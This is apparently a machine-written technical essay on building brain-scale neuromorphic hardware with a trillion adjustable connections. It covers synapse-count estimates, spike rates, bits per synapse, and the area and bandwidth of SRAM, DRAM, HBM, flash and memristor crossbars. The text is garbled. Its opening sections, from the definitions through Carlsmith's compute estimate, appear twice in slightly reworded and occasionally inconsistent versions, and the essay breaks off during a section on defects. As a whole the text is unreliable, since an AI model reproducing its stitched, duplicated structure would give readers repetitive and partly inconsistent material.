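# Brain-scale neuromorphic hardware: whether a trillion adjustable connections can be built, when, and at what cost

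## What a trillion variable-strength connections would mean

Neuromorphic hardware is electronics organised like a nervous system. In an ordinary computer, the processor fetches numbers from a separate memory, works on them and sends the results back. In a neuromorphic chip, the memory sits beside the circuits that use it, and the parts of the chip communicate mostly by short pulses. The review *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) adds that such systems can learn locally, with each part adjusting itself from the signals that reach it. Engineers have built neuromorphic chips since the 1980s, mostly small ones for jobs with tight limits on power and weight.

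A brain-scale machine would have about a trillion (10¹²) connections of adjustable strength and run as fast as a brain. Whether present technology could produce one depends on which brain is meant, how finely each strength must vary, whether the machine must change the strengths by itself, and whether a cabinet full of chips counts.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends its own. Each signal is a spike, an all-or-nothing electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels along a fibre called the axon. The axon branches and forms junctions, called synapses, with other neurons. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to produce a spike. The size of that effect is the strength of the connection, which engineers call its weight.

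Spikes from a given neuron are all very similar, so much of what a network does depends on the strengths of its connections, which change with experience. An electronic imitation therefore has to store a strength for every connection and apply it when a spike arrives. One spike passing through one connection is called a synaptic event, the natural unit for comparing speeds.

### Which brain has a trillion synapses

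Nobody has counted the synapses in a human brain. Published totals are estimates, made by multiplying an average per neuron by a number of neurons or an average per unit of volume by a volume, and they differ by a factor of ten. Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* gives 86 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses. In The Transmitter's *From tiny slice, researchers lay bare beauty of mouse brain*, Narayanan Kasthuri, a neurobiologist at the University of Chicago, spoke of "something like a quadrillion" (10¹⁵). With 86 billion neurons, these totals imply an average of roughly 1,200 or 12,000 synapses per neuron.

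Brain volume gives a partial check on the synapse count. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal across mammalian brains* (2023) uses an average density of 5 × 10¹¹ synapses per cubic centimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts the volume of the human brain at 1,200 cubic centimetres. Multiplying the two gives 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which is probably too high because much of the brain is white matter, which is mostly fibres and has few synapses. The evidence doesn't narrow the estimate much further than 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

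Measurements for the mouse are better, although they don't agree especially well either. *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* multiplies a measured density of 0.72 synapses per cubic micrometre by a neocortex volume of 123 cubic millimetres to get about 89 billion synapses, in less than a third of the brain's volume. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives the whole mouse brain about 75 million neurons in 420 cubic millimetres, with cortical density approaching one synapse per cubic micrometre. If the whole brain were as dense as cortex, it would have about 4 × 10¹¹ synapses. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception in the mouse brain* reports somewhat more than 500 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or just over 0.5 per cubic micrometre, which is lower than both of the other densities.

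Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020) report higher densities in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*. They identified 10,460 synapses one by one in 4,905 cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory, or about two per cubic micrometre. They then used fluorescent labels to extend the estimate to the rest of the brain, and obtained 1.4 to 1.9 per cubic micrometre in one area of cortex but only 0.5 to 0.6 in the cortex of the cerebellum. These figures are minimums because the labels miss some synapses. Multiplying the densities by the volume of the whole brain gives between 2 × 10¹¹ and 8 × 10¹¹ synapses, but this multiplication overstates the total because the microscope samples avoided cell bodies and blood vessels.

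The figure of a trillion that people often quote for the mouse therefore looks like the top of the plausible range. A machine with 10¹² connections would match one mouse brain, or perhaps as many as five, and would have between 0.1% and 1% of the connections in a human brain. The term "brain-scale" is fair for a small mammal's brain but a large overstatement for a human's.

### How fast the machine must run

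The best-known attempt to put numbers on the brain's computation is one that Joseph Carlsmith made for Open Philanthropy, summarised in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). He takes 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second as the most plausible average, and notes that many other estimates assume more. Single neurons can fire tens of times a second or faster in bursts, and a machine with no headroom above the average would fail when activity rises. A specification of 0.1 to 10 uses of each connection per second covers his range and leaves a margin. For 10¹² connections that means:

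10¹² connections × 0.1 to 10 uses a second = 10¹¹ to 10¹³ synaptic events a second.

A machine running in real time must also deliver each spike to all its targets, typically thousands of them, within about a millisecond. This matches the timing of biology, where a signal takes roughly a millisecond to cross a synapse and from about one millisecond to some tens of milliseconds to travel along an axon, depending on the axon's length and insulation. Electronic signals are easily fast enough for one such delivery, but the volume of traffic is a problem because, at the upper rate, ten billion events occur every millisecond.

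A designer could ignore spikes and update every connection each millisecond. That would take 10¹⁵ updates a second, a hundred to ten thousand times the number of synaptic events, and most of them would change nothing. Avoiding these unnecessary updates is much of the case for spike-based hardware. Estimates of the brain's computing power also differ partly because some count time steps and others count spikes. Carlsmith lists counting by time steps among the choices that push estimates up.

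Carlsmith's own estimate is in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the additions and multiplications by which computer makers rate their machines. He asks how many would be enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain performs, not how many the brain is "equivalent" to. The method he trusts most allows 1 to 100 operations for each synaptic event, plus 100 to 1,000,000 a second for each neuron's decision whether to fire, and gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Scaling up from artificial models of the retina or of its functions gives 10¹² to 10²⁰. He considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and puts less than 10% on needing more than 10²¹. I would not rely on the 10¹⁵ figure, and Carlsmith warns that the science is far from settled.

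## What a trillion variable-strength connections would mean

Neuromorphic hardware is electronics organised like a nervous system. An ordinary computer's processor fetches numbers from a separate memory, works on them and sends the results back. In a neuromorphic chip, the memory sits beside the circuits that use it, and the parts communicate mostly by short pulses. *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a review of the field by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), adds that such systems can learn locally, with each part adjusting itself based on the signals that reach it. Engineers have built chips of this kind since the 1980s, often for jobs where power and weight are limited.

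A brain-scale neuromorphic machine would have about a trillion (10¹²) connections of adjustable strength and run as fast as a brain. Whether present technology could produce one depends on which brain is meant, how finely each strength must vary, whether the machine has to change the strengths by itself, and whether a cabinet full of chips counts.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends out its own. It signals with spikes, which are all-or-nothing electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and travel down a fibre called the axon. The axon branches and forms junctions, called synapses, with other neurons. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of that effect is the strength of the connection, which engineers call its weight.

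Spikes from a given neuron are all much alike, so much of what a network does depends on the strengths of its connections, which change with experience. An electronic imitation must therefore store a strength for every connection and apply it when a spike arrives. One spike passing through one connection is a synaptic event, the natural unit for comparing speeds.

### Which brain has a trillion synapses

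Nobody has counted the synapses in a human brain. Estimates come from multiplying an average per neuron by the number of neurons, or an average per unit of volume by the brain's volume, and they differ by a factor of ten. Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* gives 86 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses. Narayanan Kasthuri, a neurobiologist at the University of Chicago, spoke of "something like a quadrillion" (10¹⁵) in The Transmitter's *From tiny slice, researchers lay bare beauty of mouse brain*. With 86 billion neurons, those totals work out to averages of roughly 1,200 and 12,000 synapses per neuron.

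Multiplying synapse density by brain volume gives a partial check on the number of synapses. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal across mammalian brains* (2023) uses an average density of 5 × 10¹¹ synapses per cubic centimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives the human brain's volume as 1,200 cubic centimetres. The product is 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which is probably too high, since much of the brain is white matter, mostly fibres with few synapses. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

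Measurements for the mouse are better, although they don't agree especially well either. *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* multiplies a measured density of 0.72 synapses per cubic micrometre by a neocortical volume of 123 cubic millimetres to get about 89 billion synapses. The neocortex is less than a third of the brain's volume. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives the whole mouse brain about 75 million neurons in 420 cubic millimetres, with cortical density approaching one synapse per cubic micrometre. If the whole brain were as dense as cortex, it would have about 400 billion synapses. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception in the mouse brain* reports somewhat more than 500 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which is a lower density than in either paper.

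Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020) found higher densities. In *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, they individually identified 10,460 synapses in 4,905 cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory, or about two per cubic micrometre. They then used fluorescent labels to extend the estimate to the rest of the brain, and obtained 1.4 to 1.9 per cubic micrometre in one area of cortex but only 0.5 to 0.6 in the cortex of the cerebellum. These figures are minimums because the labels miss some synapses. Multiplying them by the volume of the whole brain gives between 2 × 10¹¹ and 8 × 10¹¹ synapses, but this step overstates the total because the microscope samples avoided cell bodies and blood vessels.

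The figure of a trillion connections often quoted for the mouse brain looks like the top of the plausible range, or a little beyond it. A machine with 10¹² connections would have as many as one mouse brain, or perhaps as many as five together, but only 0.1% to 1% as many as a human brain. "Brain-scale" is therefore a fair description only by the standard of a small mammal.

### How fast the machine must run

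The best-known attempt to put numbers on the brain's computation is one that Joseph Carlsmith made for Open Philanthropy, summarised in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). He takes 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second as the most plausible average, and notes that many other estimates assume more. Single neurons can fire tens of times a second or faster in bursts, and a machine with no headroom above the average would fail when activity rises. A specification of 0.1 to 10 uses of each connection per second covers his range and leaves a margin. For the whole machine that means:

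10¹² connections × 0.1 to 10 uses a second = 10¹¹ to 10¹³ synaptic events a second

Running in real time also limits how long each spike can take to reach its targets, which typically number in the thousands. In the brain, a signal takes roughly a millisecond to cross a synapse, and from about one millisecond to some tens of milliseconds to travel along an axon, depending on the axon's length and insulation. The machine's delays can be no longer than these, which means about a millisecond for the shortest paths. Electronic signals are easily fast enough for one such delivery, but the volume is difficult to handle, because at the upper rate ten billion events occur every millisecond.

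Hardware that ignored spikes and updated every connection each millisecond would make 10¹⁵ updates a second. That is a hundred to ten thousand times the number of synaptic events, and most of the updates would change nothing. Avoiding this wasted work is much of the case for spike-based hardware. Some of the disagreement about the brain's computing power also comes from whether estimates count time steps or spikes, and Carlsmith lists counting time steps among the choices that push estimates up.

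Carlsmith's own estimate is in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the count of additions and multiplications that computer makers use to rate their machines. He asks how many would be enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain performs, not how many the brain is "equivalent" to. The method he trusts most assumes 1 to 100 operations for each synaptic event, plus 100 to 1,000,000 a second for working out whether each neuron fires, and gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s overall. Scaling up from computer models of the retina gives 10¹² to 10²⁰. He considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and puts less than 10% on needing more than 10²¹. The range is too wide to rely much on the central figure, and he warns that the science is far from settled.

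For a machine with 10¹² connections, Carlsmith's allowances give 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, assuming 1,000 to 10,000 connections per neuron and therefore 10⁸ to 10⁹ neurons. A single V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 when Carlsmith wrote, reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so arithmetic is probably not the main difficulty. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) likewise find that memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors are the main bottlenecks in simulating mammalian brains. A specification in connections, bits and events is therefore more informative than one in FLOP/s.

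### How many strengths a connection needs

Because synapses are noisy, it was long reasonable to suppose that each one stored little more than "weak" or "strong". *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to test this in tissue from the rat hippocampus. Most excitatory synapses there sit on spines, small bulbs on the receiving neuron's branches, and the volume of the bulb closely tracks the strength of the synapse. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same branch. Both synapses have received the same signals and belong to the same neuron, so their bulbs should be the same size if learning sets strengths precisely.

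The bulbs in each pair were nearly the same size, with a typical difference (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.083 across 17 pairs. The largest bulbs in the sample had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues then calculated how many sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer must tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. Each size has to be about 17% larger than the one below, which gives log 60 / log 1.17, or about 26 sizes. That is equivalent to 4.7 bits, since 2 to the power 4.7 is about 26.

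Later work has mostly lowered the number. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the hippocampal data with non-overlapping bins and found 24 sizes, give or take five, which is 4.1 to 4.6 bits. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning) Is Nearly Maximized* (Samavat and colleagues, 2022) counted 10 states in a different layer of tissue after stimulation that strengthens synapses. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal across mammalian brains* used another method on several brain regions and found 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or 4 to 10 states. All of these studies infer strength from size in dead tissue, and the two hippocampal results rest on a handful of synapse pairs.

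A neuron also cannot read 26 levels from one spike, because release of the chemical signal is a matter of chance. Bartol and colleagues calculate that averaging out this source of noise alone takes 145 to 1,306 spikes, or about 2 to 22 minutes at one spike a second. Five bits per connection is a generous reading of the biology, since that precision applies only to the average over many spikes. Fewer bits might be enough. Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that connections with a few discrete levels store about as much as continuous ones when the number of synapses per neuron is below a certain limit.

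Storing 10¹² connection strengths takes about 0.6 terabytes at 5 bits each, or 1 terabyte at 8 bits (one byte) each, the most convenient size for digital memory.

These figures leave out the wiring. If any neuron can connect to any other, the machine must also record where each connection goes, and identifying one neuron out of a billion takes 30 bits, six times as many as storing the connection's strength. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) makes such identifiers the core of even the simplest of its three storage models for human synapses. Hardware designers can avoid most of this storage by fixing the wiring in advance, so that a strength's position in memory indicates which neurons it joins, but this restricts the network's layout.

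| Quantity | Trillion-connection machine | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Neurons | 10⁸ to 10⁹ | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Strengths at 5 bits | 0.6 terabytes | 60 to 600 terabytes |
| Strengths at 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 100 to 1,000 terabytes |
| Synaptic events a second, at 0.1 to 10 uses per connection | 10¹¹ to 10¹³ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ |

### Strengths that load and strengths that learn

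"Variable" can mean two things in hardware. In the easier case, an outside computer calculates the connection strengths and loads them, and they stay fixed until someone loads new ones. In the harder case, the strengths also change during operation in response to the spikes passing through. Brain models vary in the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a range from static weights to rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to its spike history.

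A machine whose connection strengths can be loaded would meet the question's literal requirement, since each connection can take many values and change after manufacture. But it would not learn as a brain does. Learning would also require circuits that track recent activity at each connection, and usually extra bits to store each strength, because small changes are lost if the precision is too low.

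Learning also requires rewriting the connection strengths. If every synaptic event altered a strength, each connection would be rewritten 3 million to 300 million times a year, which matters a great deal for memory devices that wear out. Biology suggests that less frequent rewriting might be possible. If synapses average over minutes before their structure changes, a machine might accumulate small adjustments elsewhere and rewrite each connection every few minutes, or some 100,000 to 250,000 times a year. The averaging times are only a rough guide to whether learning would still work well on that schedule.

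### Die, wafer and cabinet

Printing equipment limits the size of a single chip. Chipmakers print circuits on a disc of silicon, the wafer, by projecting a pattern through a mask, and the optics of standard machines expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. The largest ordinary die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer, is therefore about 858 square millimetres. The newest machines expose only half that area. A larger die is also more likely to contain a fatal defect. A single-die machine would have to fit all 10¹² connections, and the neurons and wiring that serve them, into at most about 858 square millimetres of silicon or into layers built on top of it.

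A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has about 80 times the area of the largest die. Some manufacturers leave the wafer whole and run wires across the gaps between neighbouring exposures. Others stack several dies and join them vertically in one package. Either product is a single component that a person can hold and might reasonably be called a chip, but it needs spare circuits to work around defects and a way to remove heat from a thick or very wide piece of silicon.

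Spreading the connections across a cabinet of chips nearly removes the area limit. With a thousand chips, each has to hold only a billion connections, and the largest neuromorphic machines are built this way. Adding chips increases capacity but requires more communication between them. The 10⁸ to 10⁹ neurons of a trillion-connection machine emit between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ spikes a second in total, and every spike with a target on another chip has to cross a board or a cable and still arrive on time.

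## Calculations of area and storage

Memory makers publish how many bits they fit into a square millimetre of silicon. From that figure, anyone can estimate how much silicon a trillion connection strengths would take:

area = (connections × bits per connection ÷ bits per square millimetre) + area of the circuits that read, write and route

Storing a trillion connection strengths at 5 or 8 bits each takes 5 × 10¹² or 8 × 10¹² bits. The circuit area depends on the design and is much harder to estimate.

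Published densities already include some of those circuits. *Memory*, a page of research results from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, gives a cell area of 0.021 square micrometres for the company's densest on-chip memory. Cells of that size packed edge to edge would hold 47.6 million bits per square millimetre. The finished array holds 38.1 million, so a fifth of its area is used by the circuits that read and write the cells. In an older process the share was about a third, judging by SemiWiki's cell and array figures. Neither share includes the area needed for neurons or for carrying spikes between parts of the machine.

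### Areas for four kinds of memory

Static random-access memory (SRAM) holds each bit in a loop of transistors, usually six, on the same die as the processor. It is the fastest and bulkiest of the common memories. TSMC's process, which entered volume production in 2025, fits 38.1 million bits of SRAM in a square millimetre. At that density, a trillion connection strengths take about 131,000 square millimetres at 5 bits each and 210,000 at 8 bits. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so the strengths would fill 1.9 to 3.0 wafers. If the machine can use only the largest square that fits inside each wafer, it needs three to five.

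Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of ordinary computers, holds each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Choe (2025), in *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook*, reports measured densities of 431 to 447 million bits per square millimetre for chips from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. At these densities, storing the connection strengths takes about 11,000 or 18,000 square millimetres, which is 13 to 21 times the area of the largest die and a sixth to a quarter of a wafer. Newer chips are denser. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, a review of a leading chip-design conference, estimate 590 million bits per square millimetre for SK hynix's latest DRAM, and Micron's *1 gamma technology brief* gives over 30% more bits per wafer than the generation Choe covers.

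High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies with vertical wires running through them. Samsung (2026) began mass production of the current version, HBM4, in February 2026, and Micron began volume shipments in the first quarter, according to Evertiq's *Micron begins volume shipment of HBM4 36GB 12H* (2026). A stack of 12 dies holds 36 gigabytes, so storing a trillion connection strengths would take 18 stacks at 5 bits per connection, or 28 at 8 bits. Ahmad and colleagues describe a TSMC test package with 12 stacks, apparently modelled on AMD's MI450 processor. Two such packages would be enough at 5 bits, and three at 8 bits. With the 48-gigabyte stacks that Micron has sent to customers as samples, a single package would hold 4.6 bits per connection.

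Flash memory traps charge inside each transistor, where it stays without power. Makers now stack more than 300 layers of cells, and each cell stores four bits by holding one of 16 amounts of charge. DQIndia's *SK hynix unveils world's first 321-layer QLC NAND, targets 1H26 commercial launch* reports that mass production of one such chip has begun, and Ahmad and colleagues give its density as 28.8 billion bits per square millimetre. At that density, a trillion strengths of five or eight bits each would take 174 or 278 square millimetres, at most a third of the area of the largest die. The actual die is smaller and holds 2 terabits, so the machine would need three or four. Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) describes a chip developed with Sandisk that stores 37.6 billion bits per square millimetre. Two of these dies would contain a trillion cells,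 though in August Kioxia was still working to bring the chip to market (Kioxia, 2026).

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. The device is often a memristor, which has two terminals and a resistance that can be set and then persists. Voltages on the rows drive currents through the devices into the columns, where the currents add up, so the grid multiplies inputs by connection strengths without first reading the strengths out. Each cell can be as small as the square of the wire spacing. With wires 100 nanometres apart, that is 0.01 square micrometres, so a trillion cells take at least 10,000 square millimetres, or about 12 of the largest dies.

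Hasler and Marr (2013), in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, proposed arrays of flash-like transistors that each store a connection's strength and compute with it. They expected cells of 30 by 30 nanometres, at which size a trillion connections would occupy 900 square millimetres, just over one die. But for arrays in a 45-nanometre process they gave a density of 600,000 connections per square millimetre, at which a trillion would cover 24 wafers.

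| Memory | Bits per mm² | Area at 5 bits | Area at 8 bits | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 38 million | 131,000 mm² | 210,000 mm² | 2 to 5 wafers |
| DRAM | about 440 million | 11,000 mm² | 18,000 mm² | 13 to 21 of the largest dies |
| Stacked DRAM (HBM4) | – | 18 stacks | 28 stacks | 2 or 3 packages |
| 3D flash | 28.8 billion | 174 mm² | 278 mm² | 3 or 4 small dies |
| Crossbar, 100 nm wire spacing | 100 million devices | 10,000 mm² | 10,000 mm², if one device has 256 levels | 12 of the largest dies |

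### Holding the strengths and using them

These areas are only what it takes to hold the strengths. A working machine must also fetch them often enough to meet the specification of 0.1 to 10 uses per connection per second. The rate that a memory can support is

uses per second = read bandwidth ÷ volume stored

Adding more full devices doesn't change the ratio, since each brings its own bandwidth along with its own connections to serve.

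Flash reads too slowly to meet the specification. Kioxia's interface carries 4.8 gigabits a second on each data line, or 4.8 gigabytes a second over the usual eight lines, which is the figure in Tom's Hardware's *Kioxia's new 10th gen 332-layer 4.8 GB/s 3D NAND flash*. A 2-terabit die holds 250 gigabytes, so reading all of it takes 52 seconds, five times too slow for the bottom of the specification and 500 times too slow for the top.

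| Memory | Volume | Read bandwidth | Uses of each connection per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D flash, one die | 250 gigabytes | 4.8 gigabytes/s | 0.02 |
| DRAM (LPDDR6), one die | 2 gigabytes | 34 to 38 gigabytes/s | 17 to 19 |
| HBM4, one stack | 36 gigabytes | 2.8 to 3.3 terabytes/s | 78 to 92 |
| SRAM, one block | 4,096 rows of 145 bits | one row per clock tick | about 240,000 at 1 gigahertz |

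A designer could read data faster by using more flash dies and leaving most of each one empty. At 8 bits per connection, using each connection 0.1 times a second requires 100 gigabytes a second, or 21 dies with a still compact total area of about 1,100 square millimetres. Ten uses a second requires 10 terabytes a second, or about 2,100 dies, which occupy 113,000 square millimetres, more than half the area SRAM needs. Flash therefore has an enormous area advantage only if each connection is seldom used.

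Writing is slower still. Kioxia gives a write speed of just over 85 megabytes a second, so rewriting a full die takes about 50 minutes. A machine that learns by rewriting each connection every few minutes would need chips that write ten to twenty times faster.

DRAM passes the test with some margin, but its links take up space along the processor's edge. According to the figures Ahmad and colleagues report for Samsung, one DRAM die of this type supplies up to 38 gigabytes a second, and the matching circuit on the processor takes up 2.32 millimetres of edge. At 8 bits per connection, a trillion connections need 500 memory dies. If each die has its own link, the links need 1,160 millimetres of edge, the whole perimeter of ten of the largest processor dies.

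HBM exceeds the top of the specification by a factor of eight or nine, and its successor, HBM4E, keeps roughly the same ratio. Wccftech's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* gives 48 gigabytes at 4 terabytes a second, which is enough to read the whole memory 83 times a second. SRAM is much faster. Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* describes TSMC's memory as a block of 4,096 by 145 bits. If the block reads out one row per tick of a 1-gigahertz clock, it delivers its whole contents about 240,000 times a second. A spiking network doesn't need that speed at every connection, and SRAM takes up about 750 times the area of flash.

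These rates also assume that the memory reads long runs of neighbouring data. To process a spike, the machine reads the strengths of the sending neuron's thousands of outgoing connections, so a designer would store those side by side. But some learning rules also act when the receiving neuron fires, and the machine must then read the strengths of that neuron's incoming connections. This layout scatters those across the memory, so each read brings in mostly unwanted data, and the useful rate may fall far below the figure in the table.

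### The estimate of Indiveri and colleagues

Computing inside the memory avoids most of this traffic. *Integration of nanoscale memristor synapses in neuromorphic computing architectures* (Indiveri, Linares-Barranco and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a machine of this kind could fit a trillion connections on one circuit board.

The calculation starts with the neuron circuit, which is estimated to fit into a square 10 micrometres on a side in the 40-nanometre process of the time. A chip of one square centimetre therefore holds a million neurons. Above the transistors are two perpendicular sets of wires, with the wires in each set spaced 100 nanometres apart and a memristor at every crossing. Each neuron's square has 100 wires running each way, and so 10⁴ memristors. With one connection per memristor, a chip has 10¹⁰ connections, and a board of 100 chips has 10⁸ neurons and 10¹² connections.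 Forty boards would reach 4 billion neurons.

Indiveri and colleagues then check the traffic between chips. Each chip connects to its four nearest neighbours, over links that they assume can carry 100 million spikes a second. The total is 4 × 100 × 10⁸, or 4 × 10¹⁰ spikes a second for the board, which is 400 for every neuron. But a spike may have to cross many links, and needs at least 99 crossings to reach all of the other 99 chips. If every neuron fired once a second and every spike went to every chip, the traffic would use a quarter of the capacity; at ten spikes a second, it would need two and a half times the capacity. The links are therefore adequate for networks that fire rarely or whose connections are mostly local, and Indiveri and colleagues propose keeping most of the traffic inside the chips.

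Wires in current DRAM are closer together than the estimate assumed, and Choe gives their spacing as 33 to 39 nanometres. A memristor grid that fine would have about 80,000 crossings above each neuron instead of 10,000, and a trillion crossings would fit on 12.5 square centimetres, or one and a half of the largest dies. The assumed neuron size also looks achievable, at least for digital circuits, because transistors have shrunk considerably since the 40-nanometre process.

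The memory devices are still larger than the estimate allows. Ahmad and colleagues describe a magnetic memory that TSMC builds into its 16-nanometre logic chips. Like a memristor, it stores information as the resistance of a small element between two terminals. Its cell takes 0.0249 square micrometres, two and a half times what Indiveri and colleagues allowed. Including its circuits, the memory holds 16 million bits per square millimetre, or one bit per 0.0625 square micrometres. At that density, five bits per connection would need about 30 times the area in the estimate. The comparison is harsh, because TSMC designed the memory for cars and industrial equipment, where reliability matters more than density. But it shows that a memory a manufacturer can sell may be much less dense than one with a device at every crossing.

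Assuming one device per connection was already optimistic. Eryilmaz, Kuzum and colleagues point out in *Device and System Level Design Considerations for Analog-Non-Volatile-Memory Based Neuromorphic Architectures* (2015) that some devices change gradually in only one direction. Designers can get around this by storing each connection's strength as the difference between two devices, but this doubles the area. TSMC also says denser grids need selectors, extra elements that keep current out of cells that aren't being addressed.

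Another weak point is the number of levels each memristor can hold. Indiveri and colleagues found several distinct resistances in titanium-oxide memristors a micrometre across, which had a hundred times the area of the cell in their estimate. They expected much smaller memristors to approach just two states. Their circuit simulation used four levels, or two bits. They also built an array of 256 by 256 devices, each 20 to 50 nanometres wide, but with 200 nanometres between neighbours and no individual top wires, so they had to touch each device with the tip of a microscope probe.

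Fine wires also cause voltage loss, which the paper lists as an open issue. Resistance rises as wires get thinner and longer, so a device far from the edge of the array receives less voltage than one close to it. Eryilmaz and colleagues cite a calculation in which raising the devices' lowest resistance from 10,000 ohms to a million cuts read errors from 20% to below 1%. Large arrays are therefore difficult to build with low-resistance devices.

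I would treat the estimate as sound geometry for the wires and neurons, and as a target for the memristors.

### Stacking, and computing inside flash

Stacking adds capacity without adding to the footprint. One way to do it, used in HBM, is to finish each die separately and then join them. Each layer uses as much silicon as a separate chip, and somewhat more because the vertical wires take up area. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* gives 160 million bits per square millimetre for one of SK hynix's stacked memories, against 296 million for ordinary DRAM. Stack height is also limited, so taller stacks use thinner dies. Choe reports a thickness of 56 micrometres in a stack of eight and 37 in a stack of twelve. The HBM4 standard allows at most 16 dies, according to TrendForce.

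Flash makers instead deposit hundreds of thin layers on one wafer and etch holes through them, so that each hole becomes a column of cells. Extra layers cost much less than extra dies. Hasler and Marr expected flash to get denser by shrinking to about 10 nanometres. In the chips that Choe describes, the holes are still 125 to 132 nanometres apart, but Kioxia's chip fits one cell per 106 square nanometres of surface, more than eight times the density they predicted, and all of that gain came from stacking. TrendForce's *Kioxia, SanDisk to Demonstrate QLC NAND Using Multi-Stacked Cell Architecture* (2026) describes work on bonding several of these stacks together, with a goal of more than 1,000 layers. TechInsights' *3D NAND* projects 100 billion bits per square millimetre at a thousand layers. A trillion connection strengths would then occupy 50 to 80 square millimetres.

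If the chip computed inside the flash, the connection strengths would not have to pass through the narrow interface. A flash cell can multiply in the same way as a memristor, because the charge it holds sets how much current it passes when an input arrives. If several columns feed the same wire, their currents add up. But the cells in a column are connected in series. To use one, the chip has to switch all the others fully on, so a column of 332 cells can do only one multiplication at a time.

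This is less of a handicap than it seems, because using each of a column's 332 cells ten times a second takes 3,320 steps a second, or one every 0.3 milliseconds, which is slow for flash. But a 2-terabit die has about 1.5 billion columns, and nearly all of them would have to work at every step to reach that rate across the die. Storage chips are not designed to do this. Kioxia's has six sections, each with circuits to sense only a small part of its columns at once. A computing version would need far more sensing circuits and some way to supply the current, and these would take up area that storage flash uses for cells.

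It is very uncertain how much of flash memory's storage density would remain if the cells also had to compute. The arrays of Hasler and Marr, which did compute, had 600,000 connections per square millimetre, while Kioxia's chip has about 9.4 billion cells in the same area. Layering accounts for a factor of 332 in that difference. The remaining factor of nearly 50 reflects older manufacturing and unoptimised cells, but probably also the extra area needed to use every cell in place. The storage density is therefore best treated as an upper limit for any design that computes in flash.

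Bonding separately made wafers may help. Kioxia makes the memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, which allows better transistors on the lower wafer. Eryilmaz and colleagues similarly suggested placing neuron circuits under the memory. DRAM makers are also trying to put circuits under the cells. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung cut the circuits' share of the area from 17.0% to 2.7% this way. They expect memory of this kind in the later part of the decade.

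### Defects, neuron circuits and wiring

The area formula makes no allowance for defects. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is roughly e^(−area × defects per unit of area). With one defect per ten square centimetres, 96% of dies the size of a DRAM chip would be free of defects, but only 42% of the largest dies would be. Memory makers recover many of the defective dies by building in spare rows of cells. Even so, Ahmad and colleagues put the yield of Samsung's newest DRAM process at only around 50% in 2025, which means processing about twice as much silicon for each working chip. Stacking adds to the losses. If each of 12 joining steps succeeds 99% of the time, 11% of the stacks fail.

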